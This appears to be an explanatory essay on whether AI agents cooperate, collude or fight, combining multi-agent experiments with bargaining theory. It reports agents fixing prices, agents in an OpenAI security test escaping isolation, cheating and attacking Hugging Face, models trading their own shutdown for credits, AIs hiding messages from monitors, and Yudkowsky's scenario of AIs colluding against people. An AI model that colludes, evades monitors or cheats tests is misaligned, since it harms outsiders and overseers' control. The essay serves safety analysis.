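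The outcomes don't show that capability caused the truces, because newer Claude models differ from older ones in training as well as ability, and Anthropic didn't vary the two separately. Every run also used three copies of one model, which may understand each other more easily than agents from different developers would. And because the agents had no stated payoffs, the experiment can't show whether a truce was an equilibrium, meaning that no single agent could have gained by breaking it.

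Another of Anthropic's experiments better supports the claim of independence. Groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but often produced conflicting changes that they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and completed most of its changes.

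Capability mattered more when agents had to pool what they knew. Each agent in a group of four held facts that the others lacked, and the facts all four held favoured the wrong decision. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the weaker groups failed at exchanging and weighing information, not at drawing the conclusion. But the agents had no conflict of interest, so this test measures coordination rather than resistance to the temptation to defect.

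### Sellers and identical copies

Language models can collude far more quickly than simple learners. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each bought the same goods at the same cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still colluded by matching the prices on a public list to the penny. The simple learners studied by Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. A language model could tell the others in the first round that a price war would hurt them all, so they didn't have to learn this by trial and error.

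Copies of the same model tend to choose alike, which can help or harm them. If two copies in a prisoner's dilemma always made the same move, they would earn 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so cooperating would be the better choice. But similarity doesn't ensure that they cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another test, agents sharing a system that could process only a limited number of jobs flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

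This similarity also limits what many of the experiments can show. GovSim, *The Memory Curse* and Liu and colleagues' comparison all let a model play only copies of itself, so a high cooperation rate doesn't show how the model would fare against an exploiter. CoopEval is more informative on this point because it mixed different models. When they played once with no mechanism, GPT-4o earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, because the other models exploited its cooperation.

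### Agents that sacrifice their own success

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI security test found a way to communicate. They worked together to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to obtain information for the group.

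In the incident, capable agents cooperated on a large scale without anyone asking them to, and this harmed outsiders. The agents may have lost little through their apparently altruistic sacrifices, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete. Some agents sought out recruits that had little of their budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard to take part.

i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they gave in to repeated requests. They may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing. Or their developers may have trained them in groups and rewarded the group's success. Rubin presents all three as hypotheses.

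Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that the agents were largely copies of one another, so shared identity may also explain their cooperation. Copies may cooperate because they value the group, because they have the same goals, or because they can guess what the others will do. An agent that values the group should keep helping a copy when their rewards conflict, while an agent that helps only because they share a goal should stop.

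Perrault and Wilder tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated world where models earn credits, pay for their own upkeep, and shut down if their balance falls below zero. Each model chose how to divide credits and tasks between itself and another model, and the researchers varied their description of the other model.

GPT-5.6 Sol was usually willing to be shut down if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 extra credits, but it almost never accepted the same offer for a "fork" of itself. Both prompts said the other model had a copy of its entire context, so the word alone made the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more generous with credits when it knew future partners would see its choices, which suggests it took its reputation into account. GLM 5.3 behaved in broadly the same way.

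Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly any other model as highly as its own, and it would shut down to keep another model running. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which it was more willing to let shut down. Its choices changed little when others could see them. All three models are advanced, so the contrast between them probably comes more from training than from capability.

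Changing the prompt altered these results considerably. In one version, the researchers told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and measure the average number of credits a model earned. Cooperating with copies is especially useful under those conditions, because a gain for any copy raises the model's average. Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies over other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative, even towards copies of themselves, and mostly took whatever credits they could get immediately.

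## Whether highly intelligent agents would avoid conflict

Kant thought that intelligent devils could live in peace if they had the right constitution. Some writers on AI go further and argue that sufficiently intelligent agents would avoid fighting even without a government.

### The argument that intelligence is enough

The argument starts from the fact that fighting wastes resources. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 10 whether it wins or not, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60. Intelligent agents should be able to find such a split and make a binding agreement to it, and if they can, they have no reason to fight.

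Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on this kind of ability in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent, because they could reason about each other's code. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips has to check designs made by another AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and the checker approves them because it can verify the commitment. Yudkowsky adds that AIs with only human-level intelligence couldn't do this.

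A related proposal is that rival AIs merge by jointly building a successor that pursues both their goals, weighting each goal according to how well its owner would have done in a war. In the example above, the successor would spend half the prize on each goal, and both sides would keep the 10 they would lose by fighting.

Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in wars between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proves that a bargain both sides prefer to war exists under broad conditions. If side A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B shares c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer to war any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. The proof assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Even if each side expected to gain by fighting, an explanation of a war between rational states must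 therefore include what kept them from a deal that was better for both.

### Secrets and the reasons to keep them

One obstacle is disagreement about who would win. If each side is too optimistic, the range of acceptable splits shrinks and then disappears:

| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | Least that each will accept | Splits that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 to 60 |
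| 60% | 50 | 50–50 only |
| 70% | 60 | None |

Intelligence should remove some of this disagreement. Fearon draws on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two sides disagree only because the world is complicated, at least one of them has reasoned imperfectly. Even when their information differs, each should treat the other's confidence as a sign that the other may know something it doesn't.

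Better reasoning can't supply facts that the other side is hiding. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better information about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan couldn't just announce this, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

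War is possible even if both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A's cost of fighting is 10, while B's is equally likely to be 10 or 40, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight. If A demands 60, B accepts whatever its cost. If A demands 90, B accepts only if its cost is 40, so A gets 90 half the time and a war worth 40 the other half, for an average of 65. A therefore does best to demand 90, even though this leads to war half the time. A more intelligent A would make the same demand, because A hasn't miscalculated.

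A can't avoid the risk by asking B about its costs, because B would say 10 in either case. In July 1914 Russia told Germany it would not tolerate Austrian action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something it wouldn't do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that such signals can increase the risk of war.

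Advanced AIs might have better ways to disclose secrets. B could promise A a larger share if an inspection confirmed that A had a hidden advantage. A program that both sides trusted could carry out the inspection and report only its conclusion, so A wouldn't have to reveal the advantage itself. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, describes a similar method for regulating AI, in which developers test their models privately and share only the results with evaluators.

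If A asks for such an inspection, however, it reveals that it has something to hide, and B may start looking for it. Both sides must also be sure that the inspector examined everything and that neither kept a weapon elsewhere. A more intelligent agent is better at both inspection and concealment, so it is unclear whether greater intelligence would make inspections more reliable.

Secrets don't make war certain, however. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since many disputes meet them and still end in a deal. On his account, explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

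### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, for example, each side expects 55 from a surprise attack and will keep an agreement only if it gets at least that much. No split gives both sides 55, even though an even split would be better for both than open fighting, in which neither has the advantage of surprise. Repeated dealings don't help either, because a side that has been destroyed can't retaliate in the next round, as tit for tat requires.

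Fearon doubts that such an extreme advantage has caused many wars by itself, since the European powers had the same weapons and stayed at peace until 1914. He thinks smaller advantages make war more likely by narrowing the range of splits that both sides would honor.

He considers changes in relative power more important. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war gets everything from then on. The sides are evenly matched this year, but from next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. If the declining side fights now, it expects half of 1,000, minus 10, or 490. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. After that, its rival only has to offer what the declining side could expect from a war, which is 10% of 900, minus 10, or 80. Waiting is worth at most 180, so the declining side attacks.

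An even split for all ten years would give each side 500, more than the 490 either expects from war. The rising side would gladly promise this, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. The declining side fights because of the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this analysis to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human-level power. AI capabilities grow as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and could grow faster if AIs improve one another. People might therefore expect any bargain made today to get worse for them. Some bargains would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and people would be in a weaker position if they allowed the AI to improve itself. Goldstein suggests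 limiting how quickly capabilities grow and measuring them better.

His argument concerns wars between AIs and people, but the problem of shifting power applies to rival AIs too. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it soon faces the same choice as the declining side in the example. Greater intelligence might make this problem worse if more intelligent systems improve faster and less predictably.

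Goldstein also models how wars stay limited. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. This is a stag hunt, and a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Human enemies have kept wars limited with the help of focal points, which are limits that stand out to both sides, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, and its data centres may be in human cities, so the two sides would lack obvious limits that apply equally to both.

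Fearon is less worried about problems of this kind because he thinks two states could easily solve them by communicating. That seems a good answer for two similar AIs, which could propose a limit, but a weaker one for AIs and people, who may not know what would count as an equivalent concession.

Indivisible prizes, such as a throne, are another possible cause of war. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because rivals can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the original example, a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 50 to each side, while a fight is worth only 40. But after the toss, the loser has nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting. The toss prevents war only if something binds the loser to accept the result, so agents intelligent enough to think of a lottery still face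 a commitment problem.

Intelligence therefore helps mainly if it lets agents make promises that others can verify. In theory, programs that can read each other's code can do this. But AIs may have to bargain before there is a reliable way to check what code the other side is running. During a rapid shift in power, the side that first opens its systems to inspection may also expose weaknesses its rival can exploit.

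The argument for peace also assumes that both sides dislike the destruction fighting causes. An agent that enjoys gambling or wants its rival to suffer might fight anyway, and intelligence doesn't rule out such preferences. But mild spite isn't enough in this example. If each side counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to itself, an even split is still worth 25 to each, while a fight is worth only 20. Both prefer fighting only if each cares more about the other's losses than about its own gains.

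### Committing before thinking

The ability to make binding promises can cause conflict, because an agent can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose one side commits irrevocably to taking 55 of the 100. The other does best to accept 45, since fighting would give it only 40. Each side therefore gains by committing first. If both commit to 55 before learning what the other has done, their demands total 110 and they fight.

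The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this danger a commitment race. An agent that works out what its rival will do may conclude that it has to give in, while a rival that commits without thinking gets the larger share. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it knows enough to choose wisely. Gilboa and Samet's limited player, which can't adapt, gains in a similar way.

The race has the same structure as the hawk-dove game. If both sides wait, they split the prize and get 50 each. An agent does equally well by committing or waiting if its rival is 50% likely to commit. If all agents commit half the time, a quarter of their encounters end in war, even though every agent is behaving rationally.

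Agents could avoid this by making their commitments conditional. Each could commit to take 55 from a rival that waits but to accept an even split with one that has made the same commitment. This works only if each can read the other's commitment before its own takes effect and both agree on what is fair, since an agent that thinks 60–40 is fair may refuse 50–50.

Another remedy reduces the harm when bargaining fails. In 2021 Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed "safe Pareto improvements" for people who let AI agents negotiate for them. The owners change their agents' instructions so that neither owner ends up worse off than before, however the negotiation would have gone. For instance, the owners might agree that their agents will toss a coin for the prize whenever the agents would otherwise have fought. A breakdown is then worth an average of 50 to each owner instead of 40, and successful negotiations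 end as before.

This works only if the agents bargain exactly as they did before. If they know that a breakdown leads to a harmless coin toss, they have less reason to compromise, and an owner who would have got 55 by negotiating may end up with a toss worth 50. The owners must therefore instruct their agents to treat the toss as no better than a fight, and each must be able to check that the other has done so. The method's main advantage is that the owners don't have to agree on a fair split or predict what their agents will do.

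A different argument is that agents can cooperate better by thinking less once they have chosen a goal. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated a stag hunt on a grid. The "rational" hunters inferred one another's targets from their movements and recalculated their plans at every step. The "willed" hunters kept pursuing a target even when the costs and benefits changed.

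In one test, a stag required four hunters and a hare was worth 1. The researchers compared hunters that recalculated constantly with hunters that planned once, at the start, and never reconsidered. The scores are the group's payoff on a scale adjusted for comparison:

| Each hunter's share of a stag | Recalculate at every step | Plan once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.716 | 0.782 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.510 |

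Hunters that planned only once did better than those that constantly replanned when the stag was very valuable, but worse when it was less valuable. Huang and colleagues think that hunters that kept replanning reacted to random changes and abandoned joint hunts too early, while a hunter that stuck to its plan was easier for others to predict.

The result doesn't establish that less thinking is generally better, even in valuable hunts. Hunters that recalculated in half or a fifth of the steps scored slightly lower than those that recalculated at every step. The rational hunters also planned as if each of the others had a fixed target, which was true of hunters that planned once but not of those that kept recalculating. Planning once may therefore have helped partly because it made the hunters' behaviour fit this simple model, and a hunter with a better model might not need to stop recalculating.

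In a separate test in which hunters could differ in how long they persisted, the most persistent usually earned less than the least persistent. In the researchers' analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, everyone else exploited the agents determined to cooperate, who did no more than keep cooperation from disappearing completely. Suspending calculation can help agents trust each other when nobody gains by cheating, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat when there is one.

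### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Even if advanced AIs can make peace with each other, people won't necessarily benefit. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, hopes that many AIs with different goals will keep one another in check. It compares this to the US Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against each other. An AI that is a small part of a large economy would benefit from preserving the rules that let it trade with the rest.

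The Foresight Institute prefers this to a single dominant AI partly because of the danger of a first strike. As in Fearon's problem of shifting power, a government that believes a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world has a reason to attack now, even if the belief is false.

Yudkowsky thinks that in a world with 20 superintelligences and humanity, the superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He therefore doesn't expect them to act as checks and balances on each other. The Constitution works partly because officials find it hard to coordinate in secret, but advanced AIs might not find this hard.

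Bargaining theory partly supports his concern, because what each side can demand depends on what it could win by fighting. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning resources worth 100 and would lose only 1 by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than 98. A peaceful agreement could therefore leave people with almost nothing. Goldstein excludes AIs this powerful from his analysis because they would lose so little in a conflict. But Yudkowsky's prediction also depends on AIs being able to verify one another's commitments, and secrecy and enforcement problems could prevent that even among superintelligences.

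The engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent collusion by giving a task to several different AI systems, having others look for faults in the answers, keeping each system from remembering earlier tasks, and telling it only what it needs to know. A single honest critic could then expose a deception. Goldstein likewise suggests that AIs with very different designs would find it harder to act together.

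These measures remove several of the conditions that help simple agents cooperate. A system that keeps no memory between tasks can't reciprocate, and one that can't identify the system it is checking can't favour a partner. However, copies of one model may act alike even without memory or messages. Drexler's requirement that the systems be truly different is therefore essential, and it may be hard to meet if developers train their models on much the same data.

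AIs less capable than the superintelligences in Yudkowsky's example can already collude, as Anthropic's price-fixing sellers and the agents in OpenAI's security test did. AIs can also hide messages in ordinary text. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI giving investment advice had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the warning. The researchers had set up the situation, so the experiment shows that such models can communicate secretly, but not that they would choose to.

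Preventing collusion between AIs can make it harder to prevent war between them. Shared designs, readable code and private channels would help rival AIs verify each other's promises and avoid a fight, but the same tools would help an AI and the AI meant to check it collude against the people relying on them. Developers could isolate AIs that check each other's work while letting AIs that represent rival owners inspect each other and negotiate. That separation would be hard to maintain if copies of the same model did both jobs.
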